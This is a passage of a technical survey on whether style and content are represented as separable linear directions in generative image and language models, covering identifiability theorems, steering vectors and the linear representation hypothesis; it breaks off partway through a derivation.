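# Style as a direction in generative models: how style and content separate inside image and language models

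## What style, content and direction mean

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images or text after training on a large collection of existing ones. A user who types "a cat, in watercolour" asks for a subject (the content) and a manner of depicting it (the style), and the network turns both into long lists of numbers. Researchers have studied whether these numbers represent style separately from content. One fixed change to the numbers may turn a photograph of anything into a watercolour of the same thing, or a casual sentence on any topic into a formal one. In that case, style is a *direction* in the model. How far this idea holds depends a good deal on how one defines style.

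### Style and content

In ordinary usage, content is what a work depicts or says, and style is how it does so. Gombrich (1968), in *Style*, defined style as "any distinctive, and therefore recognizable, way" of doing or making something, and argued for reserving the word for cases where the maker could have done otherwise. Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, rejected both the requirement of choice and the strict division between what and how. If one historian of a period writes about battles and another about social change, they differ in what they say, but this is also a difference in literary style. For Goodman, a style is a set of features that, like a signature, ties a work to an author, period or school, and some of those features belong to the content. He kept a weaker condition, that style is distinct from content so long as "what is said may vary nonconcomitantly with ways of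 saying". Experiments need roughly this condition. Subject and manner must be able to vary separately, but no two sentences need to have exactly the same meaning.

Linguists locate style in tone, word choice and syntax, which speakers adjust to the social occasion, according to *Style Extraction on Text Embeddings Using VAE and Parallel Dataset* (2025). By contrast, according to the review *Text Style Transfer* (2020), machine-learning researchers working on text often treat any attribute labelled in a dataset as style, and two of their most popular benchmarks are formality and sentiment (positive or negative).

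It is doubtful whether sentiment counts as style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, compared "this place has great candy" with "this place has awful candy". Most readers would say these sentences have the same style but different meanings. If sentiment counts as style, the only content left is that the place has candy, so "this place has cotton candy" would mean the same as "this place has great candy". Tikhonov and Yamshchikov proposed that a style should be able to carry any content, so that changing style becomes a parallel shift along a style coordinate. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) agrees with them, and explains that sentiment remains a standard test because large datasets exist and sentiment is easy to recognise. A direction for sentiment is weak evidence about style in this stricter sense, because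 moving along it changes what the sentence asserts.

Colour causes similar trouble in images. Networks that learn to recognise objects often train on pictures with randomly altered colours, which teaches them to disregard colour. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, removed those alterations when they trained a network to recognise artists' styles, because colour helps identify an artist. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MegaStyle++*, also count colour as style, but they record only the dominant and accent colours, reasoning that the arrangement of colours across a picture largely follows from its subject. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) instructs an AI judge to include the proportions of the major colours, including those of large background areas, in the style score. That judge would count the large area of blue in a seascape as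 style, while Gao and colleagues would attribute it mostly to the sea.

Fonts are about the easiest case, as *A Deep Factorization of Style and Structure in Fonts* (2019) points out, because the content is just which character is shown. Elsewhere the labels depend on the task. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, used the two words for any pair of independent factors. In one of their experiments, a person's identity is the style because the task is to recognise head poses in unfamiliar faces, while in another it is the content because the task is to show the same face under new lighting. Researchers who experiment on generative models mostly follow this practice, treating whatever they hold fixed as content and whatever they let vary as style.

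### Where the numbers are

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that computes an image in one pass from a list of random numbers, called the code z. During training, a second network, the discriminator, classifies images as real or generated, and the training procedure adjusts the generator until its images pass for real ones. *Style Transfer* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives the equations. The space of all possible codes z is a *latent space*, and every point in it corresponds to an image. Some GANs, including StyleGAN, first convert z into a second code, which gives researchers another space to search.

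The network in a diffusion model is trained to reverse a fixed procedure that adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it on each pass, guided by an encoded version of the prompt. No single compact code determines the whole picture in the way z does. Researchers can look for style in the noisy image (or a compressed form of it), in the encoded prompt, or in the numbers inside the network, which differ from step to step and from one patch of the image to the next.

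A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A final matrix, the *unembedding*, turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The relevant latent space is the space of these lists at a chosen layer. Because each token has its own list, the style of a paragraph is spread over many lists.

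### Directions and how to find them

The list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token or image patch is an *activation*, h. With d entries it is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector v in the same space, and moving along it means adding a multiple of it. *Steering* does this while the model runs:

h′ = h + a v

The number a sets the strength, and the later layers compute from h′ in place of h.

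The simplest way to compute v is to take the *difference in means*, which is the average activation over examples with the style minus the average over examples without it. The *projection* of h onto v, (h · v)/|v|, measures how far h lies along v. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe computes w · h + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples, and predicts the style when the result passes a threshold. When one direction isn't enough, researchers look for a *subspace*, the set of all vectors they can make by combining a few directions. They compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

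A toy model with two-number activations makes this concrete. Let the first number carry the subject and the second the style.

| Subject | Photo | Watercolour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| House | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) |
| House, altered version | (4, 0) | (5, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the first two rows, the style difference is (0, 2) for both subjects, so the difference in means is also (0, 2). Adding it to either photo gives exactly the matching watercolour.

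If the house watercolour is instead at (5, 1), the two differences become (0, 2) and (1, 1), with cosine 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71, and no single vector takes both photos to their watercolours. The difference in means is now (0.5, 1.5), and adding it to either photo gives a point about 0.7 away from the matching watercolour. A two-dimensional subspace would contain both differences, but this is trivial here because that subspace is the entire plane. In a model whose activations have thousands of entries, finding a two-dimensional subspace for style would be informative.

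The recipe also depends on balanced examples. Suppose that, in the original version, a researcher has watercolours only of cats and photos only of houses. The difference in means is then (1, 2) − (4, 0) = (−3, 2), which is mostly the difference between a cat and a house.

### Readable, steerable, separable

Style is *readable* if a probe can predict it from a model's activations, *steerable* if changing the activations changes the style of the output, and *separable* if the style can be changed this way without changing the content. Papers sometimes infer steerability from readability, or separability from steerability, but neither inference is reliable.

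Style can be readable from a model's internal values without being steerable through them. Suppose the toy model has a third number that copies the second, and the later layers give this third number zero weight. A probe on the third number predicts style perfectly, but changing that number doesn't change the picture. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, makes this distinction in its definitions. Even if a probe keeps working on altered inputs without retraining, that doesn't establish that the model uses the signal the probe reads.

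The gap between detecting a property and steering it also appears in language models, though the experiments mostly concern properties other than style. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a single direction both detects and steers output format, the property nearest to style. For hallucination, where a model invents facts, one direction separates real items from fake ones without error, but the direction that changes the behaviour detects it poorly, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a benchmark on Google's Gemma-2 models in which difference in means was the best detector of concepts, but plain prompting beat every method of steering through activations.

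One explanation is that an added vector affects the output only to the extent that it aligns with the unembedding. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports this with factual concepts in a small Gemma model. At a middle layer, the concepts were present in a nonlinear form, but a linear readout through the unembedding did not detect them, and steering had no effect. This explanation is incomplete, because *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents vectors that induce a task even though the model's unembedding cannot read the relevant information at that point. In five of ten such cases, a small nonlinear probe could read it, so some of the mismatch came from the limits of reading through the unembedding.

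A style can also be steerable without being separable from content. Adding the vector (−3, 2) from the unbalanced examples to the house photo gives (4, 0) + (−3, 2) = (1, 2), which is a watercolour of a cat. The result would get full marks on a test that scored only style, even though the subject changed from a house to a cat.

### Two older pictures of style

The idea of style as a direction assumes that style and content add. In the model of Tenenbaum and Freeman they multiply. An observation y, such as the pixels of an image, in style s with content c is

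y = A(s) b(c)

where b(c) is a vector for the content and A(s) a matrix for the style. (In a second version both are vectors, and a fixed set of weights governs how their entries multiply.) The model is *bilinear*: hold either factor fixed and the output is linear in the other. Under an additive model, y = a(s) + b(c), going from style 1 to style 2 adds a(2) − a(1) whatever the content, which is a direction. Under the bilinear model the change is (A(2) − A(1)) b(c), and it generally differs from one content to the next. In the toy, let watercolour be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). It sends the cat photo (1, 0) to (1, 2) and the house photo (4, 0) to (4, 8), so the house has to travel four times as far. With other matrices the direction of travel changes as well.

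Tenenbaum and Freeman tested the model on typefaces. They trained it on 62 characters in five fonts, then gave it a sixth font, Monaco, without the capitals A to I, and had it generate the missing letters. A free style matrix for Monaco, with 173,280 entries, overfitted and produced shapes that hardly looked like letters. A blend of the five known fonts, which takes only five numbers, gave legible letters without Monaco's character. Pulling the large matrix towards the blend gave upright, thin-stroked letters close to the real ones, though they were judged only by eye. These results also depended on how the letters were encoded. Averaging two letters pixel by pixel lays one over the other, so Tenenbaum and Freeman recoded each letter as a set of displacements of ink particles, which made averages look like intermediate shapes. The same method barely worked with raw pixels. Whether style combines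 simply with content therefore depends partly on the representation, which is one reason to look inside trained networks.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, did look there, in a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of such a network applies many filters at every position in the image. Write F(i, k) for the response of filter i at position k. The *Gram matrix* of the layer is

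G(i, j) = Σ F(i, k) F(j, k), summed over all positions k

An entry is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places, but the sum does not record where those places are. Gatys and colleagues used these correlations from several layers to represent an image's style.

Style in this sense is not a direction, because two images can differ in style even when the difference between their mean filter responses is zero. For example, suppose there are two filters and two positions. In one image, both filters respond with strength 1 at the first position only. In another, the first filter responds with strength 1 only at the first position, and the second filter does so only at the second. Each filter's average response is 0.5 in both images, but the Gram entry linking the filters is 1 in the first image and 0 in the second.

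To transfer a style, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to reduce a weighted sum of the mismatch with a photograph's features at one high layer and the mismatch with a painting's Gram matrices at five layers. A photograph of the Tübingen riverfront took on the colours and brushwork of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* while its buildings stayed in place. They concluded that the network's representations of content and style are separable, but added that the two "cannot be completely disentangled", since usually no image matches both exactly and the weights determine the trade-off. Gao and colleagues object that statistics such as Gram matrices reduce style to something like texture.

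Adaptive instance normalisation, a later simplification that Zhang and Tang describe, treats style more like a direction. It matches only the mean and standard deviation of each filter's responses to those of the style image. To do this, it subtracts the content image's mean, rescales, and adds the style image's mean. When the standard deviations already agree, this is the same as adding one vector, the style image's means minus the content image's means. That vector still depends on the content image.

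## When style and content can be told apart in principle

Tenenbaum and Freeman decided in advance how style and content combine, and they knew the font and character of every letter they trained on. A modern generator learns its own way of combining hidden factors, often from data without style labels. Suppose that every image x arises from content c and style s through some function g,

x = g(c, s)

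and that a trained generator ĝ, with its own codes ĉ and ŝ, produces images with exactly the same distribution. It doesn't follow that ĉ holds the content and ŝ the style. Whether it does is a question of *identifiability*, that is, whether unlimited data would determine the hidden factors up to some stated ambiguity. If they would not, a network could generate perfect photographs and watercolours from codes that each mix subject and manner.

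### Unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled examples alone are not enough to tell style and content apart. Informally, a representation is *disentangled* if a change in one true factor changes only one of its entries. For any two or more statistically independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A generator built on f(z) can produce the same images as one built on z. A method given only the images therefore cannot tell whether the true factors are z or f(z), and any representation that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other.

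The proof is easiest to see with one content factor and one style factor, both standard normal. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees:

c′ = (c + s)/√2, s′ = (s − c)/√2

The new factors are also independent and standard normal. A generator that undoes the rotation and then applies g makes exactly the original images, but raising c′ alone changes both the subject and the style. For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues stretch each axis until its factor is normal, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. The result therefore holds even for a square cloud of points, which rotation alone would visibly change.

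The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, though real data may be easier. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in the processes that generate real data, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. The experiments gave little sign of this. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven simple image datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The team also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. All of the models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, so the percentages may not carry over to GANs or diffusion models.

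### Pairs that share content

The rotation goes undetected because nothing in the data marks which changes leave the subject alone. Pairs of images with the same content supply this information. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs of the form

x = g(c, s), x̃ = g(c, s̃)

which in practice come from cropping or recolouring one image. They proved that a suitable encoder recovers the content up to an invertible map, ĉ = h(c), so that ĉ carries all the information in c and nothing else.

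Training makes the encoder give both members of a pair the same code. If that code depended on style anywhere, some changes of style would make the two codes differ, so codes that always match cannot contain style. An encoder that gave every image the same code would also meet this requirement, but its code would be useless. The encoder must therefore also either be invertible or spread its codes as evenly as possible, which forces it to keep all of the content. Contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of a pair together and pushes those of different images apart, approximates the second option.

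The theorem assumes that g is smooth and invertible, that the number of content dimensions is known, and that every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair. It allows style to depend on content, but it guarantees recovery of the content only.

Dependence between variables still makes such codes harder to interpret. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content and five style variables and tried to predict both from the learned content code. Content was almost perfectly predictable in every case (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect). For style, R² was 0.07 when all the variables were independent. It rose to 0.37 when variables within each group were correlated, because the content then needed fewer than five numbers and the spare capacity took up some style. It rose to 0.80 when style also depended on content, because content then partly predicts style.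 A probe can therefore read style from a code that holds only content, which is one more reason not to infer that style and content are separable just because a probe can read them.

The choice of pairs also determines what counts as style. In a second experiment, on rendered 3D objects, von Kügelgen and colleagues could recover the background's hue from the code perfectly when the pairs differed by cropping (R² of 1.00), but hardly at all when they differed by colour distortion (0.01). Hue was therefore content under cropping but style under colour distortion. Image edits can also change more than intended, as when rotating the picture also moved the object.

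### Unpaired collections

Most collections of styled work contain no pairs with the same content in different styles. A museum has paintings and an archive has photographs, but they seldom show the same scene. Researchers model such collections as several *domains* that share a distribution of content but differ in style, and train one generator to reproduce every domain from a common content code. Matching the distributions is not enough to make content and style identifiable, so each proof of identifiability adds an assumption.

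*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the assumptions under which content and style can be separated. Some earlier proofs assume that all the individual factors are independent within each domain, and need at least 2k + 1 domains for k style variables, so ten style variables require at least 21 domains. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) needs only two domains, and assumes that content as a whole is independent of style as a whole. It also notes that earlier analyses require the numbers of content and style dimensions, which are unknown in practice. Another approach allows dependence but requires sparsity, meaning that style variables affect fewer features of the data than content variables do, and different ones.

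### Style and content as orthogonal changes

Timilsina and colleagues replace both independence and sparsity with a condition on small changes. A small change to one content variable moves the image in some direction in pixel space. The directions for all the content variables are the columns of a matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian* J_c g, and they span the content *tangent subspace* at that image. The style variables likewise give J_s g and a style tangent subspace. *Differential independence* is the assumption that the two subspaces are orthogonal at every image.

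A two-pixel image shows how this condition differs from the older assumptions. Let the first pixel be c + s and the second c − s, where c is content and s is style. A small change in content moves the image along (1, 1), and a small change in style moves it along (1, −1), at right angles to the first. Both variables affect both pixels, so sparsity fails. Style and content may also be strongly correlated across the dataset, since the condition concerns only how the image changes with each.

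The theorem shows that a generator that matches every domain recovers content up to an invertible map, ĉ = γ(c), if the domains differ enough in style. This means that for any set of content–style combinations that cannot be described by content alone, its probability must differ between at least two domains. The generator also recovers style up to an invertible map, ŝ = δ(s), if differential independence holds in the true process and is imposed on the learned generator, and no style variable is locally redundant.

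The proof goes as follows.

1. The learned content code has the same distribution in every domain. If it depended on style, two domains would give some range of its values different probabilities, so it depends on c alone.
2. The true and learned generators produce the same image, so g(c, s) = ĝ(γ(c), δ(c, s)), where the learned style may so far still depend on content.
3. Differentiating with respect to s shows that the true style directions lie within the learned ones. Both sets have the same dimension, so they span the same subspace.
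4. Differentiating with respect to c gives J_c g = (J_ŝ ĝ)(J_c δ) + (J_ĉ ĝ)(J_c γ). Project both sides onto the style subspace. The left side vanishes because true content changes are orthogonal to it, and the last term vanishes because learned ones are.
5. What remains is (J_ŝ ĝ)(J_c δ) = 0. Since no learned style variable is redundant, J_c δ = 0, and the learned style does not depend on content.

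Exact right angles are unlikely in real images, so Timilsina and colleagues also allow the angle between the true subspaces to fall short of 90 degrees by up to ξ. Content remains recoverable, because the first step never used orthogonality. The learned style can now respond to content, within the bound

‖J_c ŝ‖ ≤ sin ξ × ‖J_c g‖ / σ

where σ is the least amount by which a unit change in the learned style code changes the image. If ‖J_c g‖ and σ are both 1, the bound is about 0.09 for a shortfall of 5 degrees and 0.5 for one of 30 degrees. Such a style code, taken from a painting of a cat and applied to a house, could bring some of the cat with it. The bound takes for granted that the learned generator satisfies the constraint exactly, whereas actual training only penalises departures from it.

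Orthogonality can also be true by definition, which is a much weaker result. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) average the normalised codes of an image and a restyled copy to get a content direction v, and call the rest of the code, z − (z · v)v, its style. Any vector can be split this way, and the remainder is always orthogonal to v, but it also contains any content that v misses. In their main experiments, they use two content dimensions instead of one.

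### Diffusion models

The proofs above apply to an encoder or a generator that turns one code into one image. A diffusion model has no such code, but *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) adds one. Its denoising network receives the noisy image, a style label and a *bottleneck* code computed from a nearly clean version of the image. A penalty limits how much information the bottleneck can carry, so it has little capacity for the style that the label already provides.

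Some of their assumptions are strong. The learner observes the style of every training example, content and style are statistically independent, and each image determines both. The functions involved, including the gradients of the log-densities that a diffusion model learns to estimate, must also change at a bounded rate. Under these conditions, the best solution limits the mutual information between the bottleneck and the style to at most on the order of ε, a tolerance that can be made small. With some further assumptions, combining one image's bottleneck with another's style yields images whose overall distribution is within about √ε of the true one.

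Even with both guarantees, changing an image's style can change its content, which Wang and colleagues call *content distortion*. For example, suppose content and style are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the bottleneck records only whether they are equal. The bottleneck alone gives no information about style, but together with the style label it determines the content, so reconstruction is perfect. If a user changes the label and keeps the bottleneck, however, the content flips. The outputs still have the right distribution, so a test that compares only distributions would miss the error.

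Wang and colleagues give two ways out. One is to train on synthetic examples with the same content and a nearly independent style, which amounts to bringing back pairs. The other is to assume that the data have the form

X = A Z + B G

where Z is content, G is style, and the matrices A and B map them into orthogonal subspaces. This is a version of the additive model, so style is a set of directions by assumption. For very wide two-layer networks trained on n examples of dimension d, the squared error in the recovered subspaces is at most of order √(d⁵ log³ n / n), divided by a factor that measures how strongly each subspace shows up in the data.

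These bounds are very loose. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so the first bound is informative only when n exceeds d⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. The corresponding bound on editing error shrinks only as n^(−1/32), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four billion times as much data. The actual error after training can be far lower than an upper bound. In a test on handwritten digits, with background colour as the style, the unregularised model copied its input. When Wang and colleagues added a term that trained the network to denoise from the style alone, the model recoloured the background and kept the digit.

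### When style depends on content

Real data most clearly violate the assumption that style and content are independent. Shadows depend on the shape of the object that casts them, and painters choose subjects that suit their manner. To test the effect of such dependence, Timilsina and colleagues made the colour of handwritten digits depend on the digit. They assigned each digit seven of ten colours and deliberately drew its colour from that set 80% of the time. When they fixed the style code and varied the content, a GAN that assumed independence failed to keep colours consistent. Their own model kept them consistent with its orthogonality penalty but not without it.

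The same pattern appeared in photographs of animals, where pose was the content and breed the style. For a single style code, the independence model produced a lion, a wolf and a leopard as the pose changed, while the penalised model kept to one animal. When translating between kinds of animal, the penalised model scored 7.1 against 10.5 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. That score does not measure whether pose was preserved, and the evidence for that is a set of sample pictures. All of these models were GANs, and extending the constraint to diffusion models remains future work. Breed counts as style here because the theory defines style as whatever differs between the collections, though most people would call a lion and a wolf different subjects.

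Some dependence between content and style is allowed, but von Kügelgen and colleagues require a positive probability density over essentially all combinations of the two. If an artist painted only harbours, the data contain no evidence of how that artist would have painted a horse. Orthogonality has a different weakness, because it depends on how the image is encoded. Doubling the first pixel's value in the two-pixel example turns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer at right angles, although the picture's subject and manner haven't changed.

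Text fits the assumptions less well than images do. The theorems concern smooth functions of continuous variables, but sentences are discrete. Invertibility requires each sentence to have exactly one content and one style, yet "the meeting is at noon" could appear in a formal letter or a casual message. If the two domains are positive and negative reviews, sentiment becomes the style by definition, and Tikhonov and Yamshchikov's objection fully applies.

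### Recovery up to an invertible map

Even when every assumption holds, the theorems guarantee recovery of style only as δ(s), where δ can bend and stretch the style space in any invertible way. Suppose a style consists of brush texture a and colour warmth b, and the learned code is (a, b + a²). This counts as perfect recovery because a and b can be computed from the code. If b stays at 0 while the texture rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the code moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 4), so the first step is (1, 1) and the second is (1, 3). Repeating the first step would instead lead to (2, 2), where the texture is right but the warmth has dropped to −2.

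The theorem of Timilsina and colleagues gives something like a direction. Because δ does not depend on content, changing one particular style to another adds the same vector to the learned code for every subject. However, half of that vector does not necessarily give a half-way style, and a different starting style may need a different vector. The guarantee also covers only codes trained to keep style in a separate block. The activations of an ordinary network could be any invertible mixture of style and content, as in the bilinear example, where the same change of style moved the house four times as far as the cat.

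A code can contain information without encoding it linearly. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments with 3D objects, nonlinear regression predicted the background's hue from the code perfectly when the pairs differed by large crops, but a linear fit reached an R² of only 0.20. An argument that style should form a straight direction therefore needs further premises, such as *causal separability*, the assumption that style and content can each vary freely without the other.

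## Why theory expects style to be linear

Theorists have offered separate reasons to expect a linear style direction in language models and in diffusion models, but both use logarithms. When style and content influence an output independently, their probabilities multiply. Both kinds of model work with logarithms of probabilities, which turn products into sums, so changing the style amounts to adding a term.

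### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. It grew out of word embeddings, which represent single words as lists of numbers. In some embeddings, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman", but how well the pattern held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of embeddings reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on early tests but under 30% on a larger one. One informal argument for directions is that networks consist largely of linear maps, so later layers can use a direction with little distortion (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

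The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and specifying whether the feature is merely decodable or the model uses it. By that standard, "style is linear" is too vague to test and would have to be narrowed to something like a claim about formality at one layer of one model, on a given set of emails.

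### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for the last layer of a language model. There the model has an activation λ(x) for the text so far, x, and a vector γ(y) in the unembedding for each possible next token y. Its probabilities are

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A concept can be linear in three ways. In the *subspace* sense, the vector differences between paired tokens, such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man"), all point the same way. In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe predicts the concept. In the *intervention* sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others, which is close to what it means for style to be separable.

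The first sense implies the second. If each pair differs by a positive multiple α of one vector γ_W, then

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = α λ(x) · γ_W

and the same probe works for every pair, apart from the scale α. Intervention requires a vector v with v · γ_W > 0 and v · γ_Z = 0 for every other concept Z that can vary freely of W. Park and colleagues call two such concepts *causally separable*, meaning that an output exists for every combination of their values. Language and sex are causally separable, because English and French have "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Translation into French and translation into Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both.

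The vector that measures a concept is generally not the one to add to change that concept alone. Suppose the log-odds of a formal word are λ · (1, 1) and the log-odds of one topic over another are λ · (1, 0). Adding (1, 1) to λ raises the first by 2 but also raises the second by 1. Adding (0, 1) raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

The two vectors coincide only in suitable coordinates, which training does not select. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, changes the angles between vectors but leaves all the probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore looked for coordinates in which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimated the corresponding *causal inner product* as uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis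 Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude from the same mathematics that the hypothesis is a family of claims, because steering vectors and probes change differently when the coordinates change. Evidence for one of these claims need not support another.

Parallel vectors do stay parallel under such a change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a stronger theorem. Under certain conditions, if one language model has a linear property, so does every other language model that assigns the same probabilities to text. There is no such guarantee for the image models trained without labels that Locatello and colleagues studied.

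Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving out the pair under test. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up with this average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and in a related test it did not change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

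Most of the 27 concepts concern grammar or meaning. The closest to style are translation, which changes the words but keeps their meaning, and the pairing of common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each word in a pair is a single token, whereas the style of a paragraph is spread over many tokens.

### Where the directions could come from

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why training a model to predict the next token would produce such directions. In their simplified model of language, a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines each token. The preceding text fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not sex.

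Their first explanation uses log-odds. Suppose that, whenever the text leaves a concept open, the model gives that concept the same log-odds whatever the other concepts are. For each pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, the log-odds equal λ · (γ₁ − γ₀), where λ is the model's activation for the text. All the differences γ₁ − γ₀ then have the same dot product with every λ from a text that leaves the concept open, so they have the same projection onto the space that these activations span. The condition holds when concepts are independent. For style, it would mean that a text's formality is unrelated to its topic, which is untrue of most real text.

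The second explanation does not assume independence. When the text determines a concept's value, tokens with the wrong value should have zero probability. The model can approach zero only by making the product of λ and γ₁ − γ₀ ever larger. Many directions would work, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, converges on the one with the widest margin, which is the same for every pair. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept. The argument probably applies less well to style than to sex or number, because a legal contract makes "gonna" very unlikely but does not rule it out.

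In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1. In LLaMA-2, differences between French and Spanish versions of a sentence lined up better with related word-level directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

### Limits of the argument for language models

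The theorems of Park and Jiang concern only the last layer, but the clearest evidence of linearity comes from middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. No one has explained this mismatch. Researchers who cite the theorems to justify steering at a middle layer claim more than the proofs establish.

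Most styles have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to such cases by representing a concept with several values as a polytope, a solid with flat sides. It estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts in two families of language models. A critical reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the same polytopes and the same right angles between concepts appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Right angles are also weak evidence because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal.

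Even at the last layer, moving in a straight line through activation space is not the best way to change one concept alone. Adding a vector can preserve the log-odds between "king" and "King" and still move probability from both to an unrelated word. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) observed this in Google's Gemma-3-4B in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They added a probe's vector for third-person verbs, which should turn "maintain" into "maintains", and partway through the change much of the probability went to "to". Their alternative, *dual steering*, moves the model's predicted average token vector in a straight line, which makes λ itself follow a curve. This provably disturbs other concepts as little as possible if the probe captures the concept cleanly and the concept's probability separates from everything else. In tests on Gemma and on a model that matches images to text, it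 also caused less disturbance than adding the vector.

Another argument for linearity is that a network may need it to recognise new combinations of concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied linear classifiers that learn from a few combinations and must recognise all the others. For example, a classifier might learn watercolour from pictures of cats and then have to recognise it in pictures of houses. They proved a result for two-valued concepts and standard training. If the classifiers always succeed, and give the same probabilities whichever valid set of combinations they learned from, then an image's activation must be a sum of one part per concept, and changing different concepts must move the activation in directions at right angles to each other. Several widely used image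 encoders had this structure only in part, and those that matched it more closely tended to recognise new combinations better. The result is about recognition, so it supports the claim that style is readable, but not that it is steerable.

### Concept Algebra

For image generators, the fullest derivation comes from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. A prompt rarely settles everything about a picture. "A portrait of a mathematician" leaves the sitter's sex open, though the diffusion model Stable Diffusion almost always draws a man. The paper therefore treats a prompt x as a probability distribution Q over concepts. With style z and content w, the probability of an image y is

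p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, w) Q(z, w), summed over all z and w

The *score* of the prompt is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image:

s[x](y) = ∇ log p(y | x)

The score has as many entries as the image, and each entry gives the change to one number in the image that would make the image more probable under the prompt. A diffusion model already estimates the score, up to a known factor, at every denoising step. Wang and colleagues use the score as their representation of the prompt.

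Causal separability is defined more strictly for images than for words. The image y must split into a style part y_Z, a content part y_W and a remainder ξ, with y = g(y_Z, y_W, ξ) for some smooth, invertible g. The style z may affect only y_Z, and the content w may affect only y_W. The function g can do more than add the parts pixel by pixel. It could, for example, lay brushstrokes along the outline of whatever the picture shows.

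The scores then add, for the following reasons.

1. Separability gives p(y | z, w) = p(y_Z | z) p(y_W | w) p(ξ) J(y), where J(y) is a volume factor that doesn't depend on the prompt.
2. If the prompt's distribution is also a product, Q(z, w) = Q_Z(z) Q_W(w), the sum over z and w splits into a style factor p_Z(y) and a content factor p_W(y).
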